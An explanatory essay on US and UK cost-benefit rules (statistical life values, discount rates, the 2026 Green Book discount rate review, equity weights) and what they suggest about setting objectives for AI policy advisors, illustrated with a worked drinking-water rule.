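# What government cost-benefit rules teach about choosing an objective for AI policy advisors

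## Cost-benefit rules and the objective of an AI advisor

Cost-benefit analysis is a method of judging public policies by valuing their good and bad effects in money and checking whether the gains exceed the losses. Governments use it for decisions on pollution limits, railways, vehicle safety standards and much else. It has been part of rule-making in the United States since 1981, when President Reagan ordered agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of their biggest rules. In *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, Robinson attributes its survival under both parties partly to its use in finding the option with the greatest net benefit, but more to the search it requires for impacts that might otherwise stay hidden.

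Adding up costs and benefits requires someone to judge how much a benefit thirty years away counts for today, whether a dollar is worth more in a poor household than in a rich one, and what to do with effects that have no price. Governments settle these questions in official guidance. The most relevant here are Circular A-4, the White House guidance on how US agencies analyse regulations, and the Green Book, the UK Treasury's guidance on appraising policies, programmes and projects.

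An AI policy advisor is an AI system that analyses, ranks or recommends policies for officials who make the decision. It needs a standard for judging one policy better than another. AI researchers call this standard the system's objective, meaning what it is built or told to maximise or satisfy. Anyone writing an objective for a policy advisor will face the same questions that Circular A-4 and the Green Book had to answer, and can learn from how well those answers have worked.

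### From a proposed rule to a net benefit

A US agency reports the expected costs and benefits of a proposed rule in a regulatory impact analysis. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews federal rules, has published a primer on how to write one. The primer, *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, divides the work into nine steps. To illustrate them, suppose an agency wants to tighten the limit on a contaminant in drinking water. Water utilities would have to spend $600 million now on treatment equipment, and the cleaner water would prevent 4 deaths a year for 30 years.

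The agency first explains why it needs to act. Often the reason is a market failure. For example, households cannot easily test their tap water or switch suppliers. A statute may also require the rule, or the agency may want to protect something like privacy or human dignity.

The agency next sets a baseline, its best assessment of what the world would look like without the rule. This can differ from present conditions. If a third of the utilities were going to install the equipment anyway, the analysis should count neither the deaths which that equipment prevents as a benefit of the rule nor its price as a cost. British analysts call the baseline "business as usual", and the UK government's *Green Book* (2026) warns that overstating the costs of business as usual makes government action look better than it is.

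The agency then sets a time horizon and draws up its options, including leaving the matter unregulated. OIRA asks it to compare at least its preferred option, a stricter one and a looser one. The analyst traces the consequences of each option, including side effects. In OIRA's example, stricter fuel-economy standards for light trucks may have the side benefit of cutting refinery emissions, but may also make the trucks less safe, which is a countervailing risk.

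Now the analyst puts a number on each effect where the evidence allows, and a money value on each number. Future amounts shrink to their present value, which is what a future cost or benefit counts for today after discounting. Effects without a money value go into a separate account, and the analyst describes how uncertain the estimates are. The central result is a subtraction:

net benefit = present value of benefits − present value of costs

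OIRA tells agencies to choose the option with the largest net benefit, while also considering who gains and loses and any unquantified effects, unless a statute requires another approach.

British officials do much the same calculation and call the result net present social value, but they screen the options first. Under the Green Book, analysts establish with ministers or other decision makers what a proposal is meant to achieve, then drop every option that would not achieve it, however large its net benefit. Business as usual stays in as a benchmark. Analysts then fully compare the costs and benefits of the remaining options. In optimisation terms, the government's aims act as constraints, and social value is the quantity to maximise within them.

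### The value of a statistical life

Most of the money values in such an analysis are based on willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to get a benefit. Where people buy the thing being valued, analysts start from its market price. Where they don't, analysts estimate its value from related purchases. For example, they use house prices near parks to value green space, and smoke detector sales to estimate what people will pay to lower their risk of dying in a fire. Failing that, analysts can survey people, but the UK Treasury distrusts this method because the answers are often biased or inconsistent.

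The value of a statistical life is based on willingness to pay for safety. It is the total that a group of people would pay for small cuts in risk that add up to one death avoided. The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example. Suppose 100,000 people are each offered a cut of 1 in 100,000 in their risk of dying over the next year. On average, that would prevent one death in the group, though nobody can say whose. If the average person would pay $100 for the cut, the group would pay $100 × 100,000, or $10 million, which is the value of a statistical life. It does not estimate what anyone would pay to escape certain death. The EPA proposed replacing the term with "value of mortality risk reduction" because it found the original so easy to misread.

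Agencies use different figures for the value of a statistical life. The EPA's default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which analysts update to the year of their analysis. The current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department attributes the increase to changes in prices and real incomes. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* explains that agencies multiply their figure by the number of statistical lives they estimate a rule would save.

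At the round figure of $10 million per death prevented, the drinking-water rule's benefit of four fewer deaths a year is worth $40 million a year, or $1.2 billion over 30 years before discounting. Subtracting the $600 million cost leaves an undiscounted net benefit of $600 million, and the benefit-cost ratio (benefits divided by costs) is 2. If 4 million people drink the water, each person's yearly risk of death falls by one in a million. That reduction is worth $10 a year to each person, or $300 over the 30 years, and each person's share of the cost is $150.

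The rule passes comfortably only if the analyst counts benefits over a long enough period. The UK Treasury's standard horizon for regulations is 10 years. An analyst who used it here would count $400 million of benefits against the same $600 million of cost, and the rule would fail by $200 million. Another analyst who classed the treatment plants as infrastructure would use 60 years and count all the benefits. Under OIRA's primer, agencies may also use the life of the equipment as the horizon when a rule requires a large upfront investment. These analysts would agree about the water, the deaths and the value of preventing a death, but their choice of horizon, which is a convention, would change whether the rule passes even before they applied a discount rate.

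### Winners who could compensate losers

A positive net benefit means that the people who gain from a policy could in principle compensate those who lose, leaving everyone better off, according to the EPA's account of the benefit-cost test. Economists call this the Kaldor-Hicks test, after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who proposed versions of it in 1939. A policy passes whether or not the winners actually pay the losers, so some people can end up worse off. For example, some customers of the water utilities may pay more in higher bills than the extra safety is worth to them.

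A social welfare function works differently. It is a rule that turns everyone's level of welfare into one ranking of outcomes. The simplest version adds the levels up:

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

where each u stands for one person's welfare. Other versions give extra weight to the people who are worst off, or look at nobody else.

The two approaches can disagree about the same policy. For example, a person with an income of $200,000 might be willing to pay $100 for a policy that would impose a $60 cost on a person with an income of $10,000. The policy passes the compensation test because the richer person could pay the poorer one $60 and still be $40 ahead. But if welfare is measured by the logarithm of income, a common simple choice, the richer person's welfare rises by about 0.0005 and the poorer person's falls by about 0.006, roughly twelve times as much, so total welfare falls. If the richer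 person actually paid the $60, both approaches would favor the policy.

One reason to prefer the cruder test is that it requires only amounts of money, so the analyst never has to compare one person's welfare with another's. Its defenders add that governments adopt many policies with different losers, and can redistribute through taxes and benefits. The strength of that defence depends on whether taxes and benefits in fact respond, which no single impact analysis can establish. The EPA concedes that the test "omits important aspects of the policy decision", above all the distribution of gains and losses. The UK Treasury goes part of the way towards a social welfare function by letting analysts give extra weight to gains in poorer households, provided they also show the unweighted figures.

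The cost-benefit test is least useful for policies that mainly move money between people. A tax or a social security payment costs one person exactly what another receives, so the cost and benefit cancel out, even though distribution may be the policy's whole purpose. Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center want such rules exempted from the system entirely. They argue, in an extract posted by Speck (2026) in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, that the analysis OIRA requires often fails to provide useful guidance on these rules.

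### Who writes the rules and who checks the sums

In the United States, Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993, requires agencies to assess the costs, benefits and other impacts of their major regulations. Robinson explains in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that the Office of Management and Budget, part of the Executive Office of the President, oversees the process and writes the guidance. That guidance includes Circular A-4. The 2003 version of the circular applies today because the Trump administration rescinded the 2023 version in January 2025.

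OIRA is the part of that office that reviews agencies' proposed and final rules. Under the order, agencies generally may not publish a significant rule until OIRA has completed or waived its review. "Economically significant" rules require a full analysis. The definition in OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) includes rules with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, a threshold the drinking-water rule would cross in its first year.

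Congress can override these rules. Most environmental statutes do not require a cost-benefit analysis, and some forbid one. The EPA gives the air quality standards under the Clean Air Act as an example. The Safe Drinking Water Act is the only federal environmental statute that explicitly calls for a formal cost-benefit analysis, which makes drinking water a natural setting for the example above.

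The UK Treasury writes the Green Book, which it last revised in February 2026. Departments must follow it when they propose significant public spending, and they should use it for regulations too. A separate body, the Regulatory Policy Committee, scrutinises the assessments behind new regulations. It comments on how well a department has made its case and estimated the effects, not on the merits of the policy. But according to its *How the Better Regulation Framework promotes competition* (2026), the committee may require changes or give an assessment a red rating if, for example, the department's treatment of competition does not adequately support its plan. Taxes, procurement and grants fall outside the Better Regulation Framework, according to the UK government's *Measures that require scrutiny by the Regulatory Policy Committee*.

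### Calculating under a rule and choosing the rule

British practice separates setting the objective from applying it. Ministers and the Treasury decide which effects count and how much weight each gets, while analysts calculate the results and the committee checks their work. An AI policy advisor could do either job, but they require very different degrees of trust.

Suppose officials give a system the facts of the drinking-water rule, a value of $10 million per statistical life, a 30-year horizon and a discount rate, and ask for the net benefit. The system then calculates under a given rule. It may make mistakes, but another analyst with the same inputs can find them. OIRA already asks agencies to make their analyses clear enough for a qualified outsider to understand and reproduce.

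Suppose instead that officials ask the system which limit on the contaminant would be best for the public. The system then has to choose the value of a life, the time horizon, how much later deaths count, and whose gains count for more. It also has to decide who belongs to the public. UK analysts count UK residents and normally leave out visitors, while US analysts focus on citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately. A system that makes these choices is setting the cost-benefit rule, which in both countries is the job of people who answer to a president or to ministers. An official who reads only the recommendation may never learn that the system made them.

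The two jobs are hard to separate in practice because the guidance leaves some choices to the analyst. The Green Book, for instance, lets an analyst either count a transfer as both a cost and a benefit or leave it out. An option might have £300 million of benefits and £100 million of costs, and also move £100 million from one group to another. Its benefit-cost ratio is 3 if the transfer is left out and 2 (400 ÷ 200) if it is counted on both sides, though the net value is £200 million either way. A system told to follow the Green Book and report the ratio would have to pick one of the treatments, and a system told to make the ratio as high as possible would have a reason to leave the transfer out.

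AI researchers would call the ratio a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what is wanted. Cost-benefit analysis uses several proxies, each built on another. The government wants people to live better lives, and it uses willingness to pay as a proxy for that. Many of the studies behind the EPA's figures in turn estimate willingness to pay from the extra wages that people accept for dangerous jobs. Each proxy can diverge from what it stands for, and the gap widens once somebody has an interest in the result.

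Official guidance is worth studying as an attempt at an objective because officials have had decades to see this happen and to write corrections. For instance, analysts tend to be too optimistic about their own projects, so the Treasury makes them raise their estimates of cost and duration and lower their estimates of benefit, preferably by the average error in similar past forecasts. Other corrections have been slower to take hold. According to London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026*, one of the six main problems that HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) dealt with was a continued over-emphasis on benefit-cost ratios in decisions. The 2026 edition of the Green Book tells analysts not to reject a proposal merely because its ratio falls below a threshold such as two. Even a ratio below one may be acceptable if the unpriced benefits are large enough, though such a proposal should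 face rigorous scrutiny.

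## Theory: how discounting values the future

Adding up the drinking-water rule's benefits to $1.2 billion, to set against its $600 million cost, counts a death prevented in the thirtieth year exactly as much as one prevented in the first. Official analyses do not do that. They apply a social discount rate, the yearly rate at which future effects lose weight, and turn each future amount into a present value:

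present value = amount ÷ (1 + r)^t

where r is the rate and t is the number of years until the effect arrives. The rates are real, meaning that the analyst has already taken out inflation.

| Discount rate | Present value of the rule's benefits | Net benefit | $1 million in 100 years counts today as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $896 million | $296 million | $138,000 |
| 3% | $784 million | $184 million | $52,000 |
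| 7% | $496 million | −$104 million | $1,200 |

The rule passes at discount rates of 2% and 3% and fails at 7%, with a break-even rate of about 5.2%. All three have been official rates in the United States. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 uses 3% and 7%, and the rescinded 2023 version used 2%. At 7%, the four deaths prevented in the thirtieth year count for about as much as half a death prevented today. A benefit a century away is worth 120 times as much at 2% as at 7%.

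### The Ramsey rule

Economists who derive the discount rate from human welfare use a formula named after Frank Ramsey, who asked in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) how much a nation should save. The formula compares the good an extra pound does in the future with the good it does now.

A later pound might count for less because society gives less weight to later welfare as such. Pure time preference, written δ, is the yearly rate of that reduction. A later pound might also do less good because people will be richer by then. How much less depends on the elasticity of marginal utility, written μ, which measures how fast the value of an extra pound falls as a person gets richer. If μ is 1, someone with twice the income gets half as much good from an extra pound, and if μ is 2, a quarter as much.

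In symbols, an extra pound does c^(−μ) of good for a person who consumes c. If consumption grows at a rate g, it reaches e^(gt) times today's level after t years, so an extra pound then does e^(−μgt) times as much good as it does now. Multiplying by e^(−δt) for pure time preference gives the weight on a pound in year t:

weight = e^(−δt) × e^(−μgt) = e^(−(δ + μg)t)

The weight therefore falls each year at the rate

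r = δ + μg

With no pure time preference, an elasticity of 1 and growth of 2%, the discount rate is 2%. People in 100 years would be about 7.2 times as rich as people today, so an extra dollar would do about 14% as much good for them. That accounts for the whole fall from $1 million to $138,000 in the table, so a positive discount rate does not by itself imply that future people matter less.

The three parameters require different kinds of knowledge. Growth is a forecast, and later events will show whether it was right. Pure time preference (δ) is mostly an ethical judgment. The elasticity is partly a fact about how much people gain from money and partly a judgment about inequality, since it also determines how much a pound counts for a poor person compared with a rich one. An AI policy advisor could reasonably revise the growth figure as new data arrive, but revising δ would change how much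 weight its government gives the future.

If people become poorer, the formula can produce a negative discount rate. With δ at 0.5%, μ at 1 and consumption shrinking by 1% a year, r is −0.5%, so a pound in the future counts for more than a pound today.

### Rates taken from market returns

The main alternative, the social opportunity cost of capital, sets the discount rate at the return the money could have earned elsewhere. If private investments return 7%, the water utilities' $600 million could pay households about $48 million a year for 30 years, which is more than the $40 million a year in safety that the rule gives them. On this view, the government should not make people buy the worse investment, however much it cares about their future. HM Treasury used this approach until 2003, when it moved to social time preference and the Ramsey rule.

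In a simple textbook economy, the two approaches give the same answer because people save until the return on saving equals δ + μg. In practice, taxes leave savers with less than their investments earn, and part of the 7% is compensation for risk. The argument for using the return on private capital also assumes that the rule displaces investment. If the utilities pass the cost on and households respond by eating out less, the rule mostly displaces consumption, and that return is the wrong comparison. The argument also depends on someone actually investing the $600 million and paying the proceeds to future people, who may otherwise get neither the clean water nor the money.

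### The dispute over pure time preference

Ramsey thought that discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination", though he included a discount rate in some of his calculations. The philosopher John Broome defended a similar view in *Counting the Cost of Global Warming* (1992), holding that a person's wellbeing counts equally no matter when it occurs, just as it does no matter where. Market interest rates cannot settle how much future wellbeing should count, because future generations do not take part in today's markets.

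Nicholas Stern applied this view in *The Economics of Climate Change* (2006), a review for the UK government. He set δ at 0.1%, only to allow for the chance that humanity will not survive to enjoy the benefits. That rate implies a nearly 10% chance that humanity dies out within a century. With an elasticity of 1 and growth of 1.3%, his discount rate was 1.4%.

William Nordhaus objected in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007) that Stern had taken "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner". He wanted parameters that matched the returns people earn and the amounts they save, so that governments would compare cutting emissions with other ways of investing for the future. His δ of 1.5% and elasticity of 2 give a discount rate of 5.5% when growth is 2%.

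A benefit of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $249,000 today at Stern's rate and $4,700 at Nordhaus's. Pure time preference (δ) accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates, though people often describe the disagreement as being about δ. The rest comes from the elasticity and the growth forecast, so settling the ethical argument about future people would leave most of the difference in place.

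Nordhaus also gave an example where a low δ seems to demand too much. In it, a flaw in the climate system will reduce consumption by 0.1% every year from 2200 on, forever. Under Stern's parameters, people today should give up as much as 56% of one year's world consumption to prevent this. The tiny losses add up because each later year keeps nearly all its weight. About half of the total comes from losses after 2890. If someone doubts that anything we do now will still have a predictable effect in 900 years, they can reject the conclusion without caring any less about the people alive then.

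Another objection concerns saving. In a simple economy where investment returns 4% a year and nothing else drives growth, the best share of output to save is (4 − δ) ÷ 4μ. In a 2007 commentary on Stern's review, Partha Dasgupta pointed out that Stern's values imply saving 97.5%, which would leave people today almost nothing to live on. Raising the elasticity to 2 cuts the figure to 49%. Dasgupta was criticising the low elasticity, but Kenneth Arrow had used similar reasoning in *Discounting, Morality, and Gaming* (1999) to defend a positive δ, on the grounds that people may reasonably give some priority to themselves and those close to them. The 97.5% figure results from leaving out technical progress, which makes later generations richer without anyone saving. Still, full impartiality over time could require the present generation to give up a great deal.

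I find Arrow's argument more convincing as a limit on what the present generation owes than as a reason to think later welfare is worth less.

### Why the rate might fall over time

Nobody knows what growth or returns will be in a century. Martin Weitzman showed in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998) that this uncertainty changes the rate itself. Suppose the right rate for all future years is either 2% or 7%, with equal odds. The natural response is to use the average, 4.5%. Weitzman averaged the present values instead:

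| Years ahead | $1 million at 2% | $1 million at 7% | Average present value | Single rate that gives this average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $820,000 | $508,000 | $664,000 | 4.2% |
| 30 | $552,000 | $131,000 | $342,000 | 3.6% |
| 100 | $138,000 | $1,200 | $70,000 | 2.7% |
| 200 | $19,000 | $1.30 | $9,500 | 2.4% |

After a century, the 7% scenario contributes almost nothing to the average, so the result depends almost entirely on the 2% scenario. An analyst who used 4.5% throughout would value the same $1 million at about $12,000 instead of $70,000.

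Christian Gollier showed in 2004 that a similar calculation can give the opposite result. A dollar invested for 100 years grows to about $7 at 2% and $868 at 7%. The average, $437, corresponds to a rate of 6.3%, so averaging future values makes the highest rate dominate. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted When Discount Rates Are Uncertain?* (2010). Both averages ignore how much an extra dollar is worth to people in each scenario. Once the analyst includes that, the two methods agree, and the rate falls towards its lowest possible value if the uncertainty is persistent. If good and bad decades alternate, they largely cancel out and the rate barely declines.

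### The 2026 review of the UK rate

The UK was the first country to adopt declining rates for policy, in 2003. HM Treasury set the rate at 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that. In December 2025 it commissioned two economists, Mark Freeman and Ben Groom, to examine the whole approach. They reported in June 2026. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, kept the Ramsey rule but changed most of the numbers in it:

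| Parameter | Old value | Plausible range | Recommended value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 0 or 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Elasticity of marginal utility (μ) | 1 | 1 to 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Growth in consumption per person (g) | 2% | 1% to 1.75% | 1.5% |
| Adjustment for rare disasters | none | −1% to 0 | −0.5% |

The old growth figure was the average for 1949 to 1999, and British growth has since been slower. The new disaster adjustment lowers the rate because the risk of deep recessions and other severe shocks gives society a reason to save as a precaution. The recommended values give a rate of 0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.875%.

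The reviewers describe the formula as a simplification, and they compared its result with market yields, other countries' guidance and expert opinion before settling on 2%. Inflation-protected UK government bonds yielded between 1.7% and 2.2% in June 2026, depending on their length. Freeman and Groom conclude that people often exaggerate the gap between the welfare and market approaches, at least for risk-free investments.

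Freeman and Groom then add 1% for risk, which brings the headline rate to 3%. The old 3.5% also contained an extra 1%, but it covered a vague mixture of catastrophe, individual death and projects becoming obsolete. The new 1% is there because most public projects bring the most benefit when the economy is doing well and people need the money least. A new railway, for example, carries more passengers in a boom. The 1% is a compromise between the welfare models they considered, which could justify a premium of only about 0.5%, and market evidence, which pointed to 1.9%.

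Other projects, such as pandemic preparedness and defences against the largest terrorist attacks, bring their greatest benefits when society is in trouble. At an elasticity of 1.25, an extra pound does about 2.4 times as much good if consumption has halved. A programme with a 1% chance of paying £10 million in such a disaster has an expected payout of £100,000, but does as much good as about £238,000 in normal times. For these "social insurance" projects, the reviewers replace the 1% premium with −0.5%, which lowers the rate to 1.5%. Departments would have to persuade the Treasury that a project qualifies.

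Both rates decline with time:

| | Years 0–30 | Years 31–75 | Years 76–125 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard projects | 3% | 2.5% | 2.25% | Explicit welfare analysis |
| Social insurance projects | 1.5% | 1% | 0.75% | Explicit welfare analysis |

Each rate applies only to the years in its column. A benefit of £1 million in 100 years was worth about £51,000 under the old schedule, but would be worth £78,000 under the new standard schedule and £339,000 as social insurance. The new rates decline more gently than the old ones. The old schedule came from models of historical US interest rates, whereas Freeman and Groom used UK consumption data from 1830 to 2025. Ordinary ups and downs in those data hardly lower the long-run rate. Most of the decline comes from the possibility that growth will be persistently lower, which is the kind of uncertainty Weitzman's argument depends on.

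#### One rate, and when to abandon it

Freeman and Groom want analysts to stop testing how their results change at other discount rates. They argue that a present value should express the Treasury's single best view of social welfare, and that the same rate should apply to every department unless a project's length or risk differs. For projects that affect later generations, analysts would instead show the undiscounted costs and benefits year by year, so that decision makers can discuss fairness separately.

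Other concerns go into the estimates of costs and benefits. If nature becomes scarcer, for instance, analysts should raise its price over time and leave the discount rate alone. The Green Book has had a separate 1.5% rate for health. The reviewers would instead convert health into money, let its value rise over time, and discount it like everything else. They consider growth of about 2% a year an acceptable default. If the value of a statistical life in the drinking-water rule grew at that rate, the present value of the benefits at a 3% discount rate would rise from $784 million to about $1,035 million. Cutting the discount rate from 3% to 2% instead would add less than half as much. Anyone checking an AI system's analysis would therefore need to check both the discount rate and the assumed growth in values.

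The reviewers recommend explicit welfare analysis for effects beyond 125 years, nuclear decommissioning and the largest "transformational" projects. The analyst would describe how people live with and without the project, calculate their welfare in each case and compare the totals. The Ramsey rule is unsuitable here because it assumes that the project is small and that the economy's growth is already given. A transformational project may change growth, and so change the discount rate used to judge it.

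A discount rate derived for small changes can badly understate the welfare loss from a catastrophe, because each pound is worth more to a person as their consumption falls. Suppose a disaster halves a person's consumption and the analyst measures welfare by the logarithm of consumption. Valuing every lost pound at its worth before the disaster gives a welfare loss of 0.5, while the full fall in the logarithm is 0.69. For a 90% fall in consumption, the figures are 0.9 and 2.3.

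#### Objections

The strictest part of the review is the ban on sensitivity tests, which would hide how much a result depends on the discount rate. Combining the lowest values in the review's own parameter ranges gives a rate of 0% before the risk premium, and combining the highest gives about 3.1%. With the 1% premium added, £1 million in 100 years could be worth anything from £18,000 to £370,000 today. Those combinations are extreme, but Freeman and Groom themselves describe long-term appraisals as hypersensitive to the rate. A fixed rate for the headline result makes sense because it stops departments from choosing whichever rate favours their project, but that doesn't justify keeping ministers from knowing that a project fails at a slightly higher rate.

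Freeman and Groom acknowledge that, in theory, each project should have a premium that reflects its own risk, and many of the experts they consulted wanted this. A uniform risk premium makes projects that pay off mainly in good times look better than they are. The reviewers kept the uniform premium because the UK lacks good evidence on the risks of different public projects, and because departments elsewhere have made little use of project-specific premiums.

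In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a November 2026 roundtable, Hayden Holmes points out that people cannot save or trade health as they can money. Many would accept slightly worse health now to be healthier in old age, a preference that a positive discount rate on health does not reflect. Converting health into money makes departments consistent with each other, but it does not answer this objection. Holmes also contrasts the 3% rate with a five-year government bond yield of around 5%. If that yield is not adjusted for inflation, most of the difference is inflation, and the inflation-protected yields of about 2% are the better comparison.

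#### The Treasury's decision

The Treasury has accepted the central recommendation. Parashuraman reported for Reuters on 4 September 2026 that it would cut the rate from 3.5% to 3%, to give transport, housing and social infrastructure a "fairer hearing". The Treasury published its formal response with the Budget on 28 October and updated the Green Book the same day. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. They also committed to reviewing the rate every five years. The count alone does not show whether ministers adopted the ban on sensitivity tests or the 1.5% rate for social insurance.

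The change has already caused political confusion. In September 2026 an opposition MP asked how the new rate would affect the total cost of the UK's 99-year agreement with Mauritius over the Chagos Islands. The government answered that the payments had not changed from £101 million a year in today's money (UK Parliament, *Chagos Islands*, 2026). Only their present value had changed. Level payments of £101 million a year for 99 years have a present value of about £2.9 billion under the old schedule and £3.3 billion under the one Freeman and Groom recommend. A system that reported only the present value would show the agreement's cost rising by about £400 million, even though the payments were the same.

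### The dismal theorem

The lower rate for social insurance reflects the high value of money in a disaster. Weitzman took this reasoning to its limit in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), whose "dismal theorem" is that a guaranteed extra pound in the future can have an infinite expected value today.

In a simplified example, the elasticity is 1.25, so each halving of consumption makes an extra pound 2.4 times as valuable. Consumption has a 1 in 100 chance of halving, a 1 in 200 chance of falling to a quarter, a 1 in 400 chance of falling to an eighth, and so on. Each outcome is half as likely as the one before but makes the pound 2.4 times as valuable, so it adds about 1.2 times as much to the expected value. The first ten outcomes add £0.59 to the value of the guaranteed pound, the first twenty add £3.90, and the total grows without limit.

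If each outcome were a third as likely as the one before, the total would be about £0.11. Analysts could not learn from historical records which pattern is right, because the outcomes that matter most have never happened. Weitzman argued that analysts are normally in this position. When they must estimate the variability of growth from limited data, the probability of extreme outcomes falls so slowly that the total is infinite for any positive elasticity.

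Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only if extreme outcomes remain likely enough and the value of an extra pound rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. People do not behave as if the second condition were true. They accept small risks of death in exchange for modest amounts of money, which is why agencies can estimate a finite value of a statistical life. In the example, the twentieth outcome leaves people with about a millionth of today's consumption. They would die long before consumption fell that far, so an extra pound would be no use to them.

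Nordhaus's reply removes the infinity, but the analyst must still decide where to stop counting. In the example, stopping at the twentieth outcome instead of the tenth makes the result more than six times as large. Weitzman is still right in practice that, for catastrophic risks, the result may depend mainly on assumptions about events nobody has observed. If a system maximises expected value, its advice could depend almost entirely on the cutoff its designers happened to choose.

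### How much extinction risk is worth taking?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied similar tools to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of human extinction for each year of use. Society can stop using it at any time and keep the gains. A year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption, roughly in line with official values of a statistical life.

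Society should continue as long as the extra consumption from another year of AI is worth more than the risk of losing everything. As people get richer, they have more to lose and gain less from each additional dollar. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because 10% growth divided by a 1% risk is ten. How soon that happens depends on the elasticity of marginal utility. Jones gives results for elasticities of 1 and 2. Applying the same formula to the value that Freeman and Groom recommend for the UK produces the middle row:

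| Elasticity | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 1.25 | 13 | 3.8 times today's | 13% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |

At an elasticity of 1, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Raising the elasticity to 1.25, as the UK reviewers did for unrelated reasons, cuts the acceptable risk by more than half. The yearly risk matters just as much. If it is 2%, the stopping point is a ratio of five. Society has already passed that point, so it should never use the technology.

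These numbers are not a guide to how much risk to take, because the model leaves out people not yet born, and including them would make extinction far worse. How much worse depends on the rate of pure time preference, δ. If welfare stayed at today's level forever, the whole future would be worth 1/δ years of present welfare, which is about 67 years at Nordhaus's 1.5%, 200 years at the UK's 0.5% and 1,000 years at Stern's 0.1%. Analysts using parameters chosen for railways and flood defences can therefore reach very different conclusions about human survival, and nothing in the formulas indicates that the parameters were chosen for a different question.

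### The discount factor in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a way of training an AI system by rewarding the results of its actions. It has its own version of discounting. The system usually learns to maximise

reward now + γ × reward one step later + γ² × reward two steps later + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The conversion from a discount rate is γ = 1 ÷ (1 + r), so a rate of 3% a year corresponds to a factor of about 0.97 a year. The equivalents for 2% and 7% are 0.98 and 0.93.

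The resemblance can mislead. Engineers often pick a discount factor because training works well with it, and 0.99 per step is common. If each step is a year, that is a discount rate of about 1%. If each step is a day, a reward one year away keeps only 2.6% of its weight, a far steeper discount than in any government's guidance. Matching 3% a year with daily steps would require a factor of about 0.99992.

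The right factor also depends on what the reward measures. If the reward is money, γ should reflect the full discount rate, including the effect of people getting richer. If the reward is welfare, it already accounts for richer people gaining less from each pound, so γ should reflect only pure time preference. The UK sets this at 0.5%, which makes γ about 0.995. Using 0.97 for welfare would count the effect of growth twice and give the interests of people a century away about 5% of their proper weight, or 9% of the weight that the Treasury's own δ gives them.

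A constant γ cannot reproduce a declining rate, but replacing it with the UK schedule can make a system reverse its own decisions. Suppose a system must choose between £100 million in year 40 and £102.7 million in year 41. Today the schedule applies 2.5% to that extra year, so the system prefers to wait. If it repeats the analysis 35 years from now, the same choice falls within the first 30 years of the schedule, where the rate is 3%, so it prefers the earlier payment even though nothing about the project has changed. Under Weitzman's argument, a change of plan makes sense if people have learned whether growth is high or low. A system that restarts the schedule with each analysis could abandon a long project halfway through without having learned anything.

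The discount factor used to train a system can also differ from the discount rate it uses in its advice. A language model can be trained with a factor of 1, which gives later rewards full weight, and still apply a 3% discount rate when it calculates a net benefit. Officials who want to know how an AI policy advisor values the future have to check the discount rate in its analysis and the growth rates it assumes for the things being valued.

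## Theory: whose gains count for more

The elasticity of marginal utility lowers the weight of a pound that goes to richer people in the future. If that reasoning is sound, it should also apply to richer people alive today. An equity weight applies it through a multiplier that makes a gain to a poorer person count for more.

### The equity-weight formula

An extra pound does y^(−μ) of good for a person with income y, where μ is the elasticity. Dividing this by the good the pound does at a reference income, usually the national median, gives the weight:

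equity weight = (income ÷ reference income)^(−μ)

The 2026 Green Book sets μ at 1.3, and the 2023 version of Circular A-4 set it at 1.4. Freeman and Groom proposed 1.25 for both discounting and equity weights. At half the reference income, these values give weights of about 2.5, 2.6 and 2.4.

| Income relative to the reference | μ = 0 | μ = 1.25 | μ = 1.3 | μ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 7.0 |
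| Half | 1 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice | 1 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Ten times | 1 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

British analysts adjust household incomes for size and composition before applying the formula, because a single person lives better on £30,000 than a family of four. They then compare the median income of the affected group with the national median. The UK government suggests testing a range of weights, since analysts rarely know a group's median income exactly.

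Using one median for a whole group can also distort the result. Suppose a third of a town's households have a quarter of the national median income, a third have half of it and a third have exactly the median. The town's median is half the national figure, so the Green Book formula gives everyone a weight of 2.5. But if each household receives the same amount and is weighted by its own income, the average weight is 3.2. Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025) report in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* that the final text of the 2023 Circular described weighted estimates as more informative when analysts break the costs and benefits down more finely.

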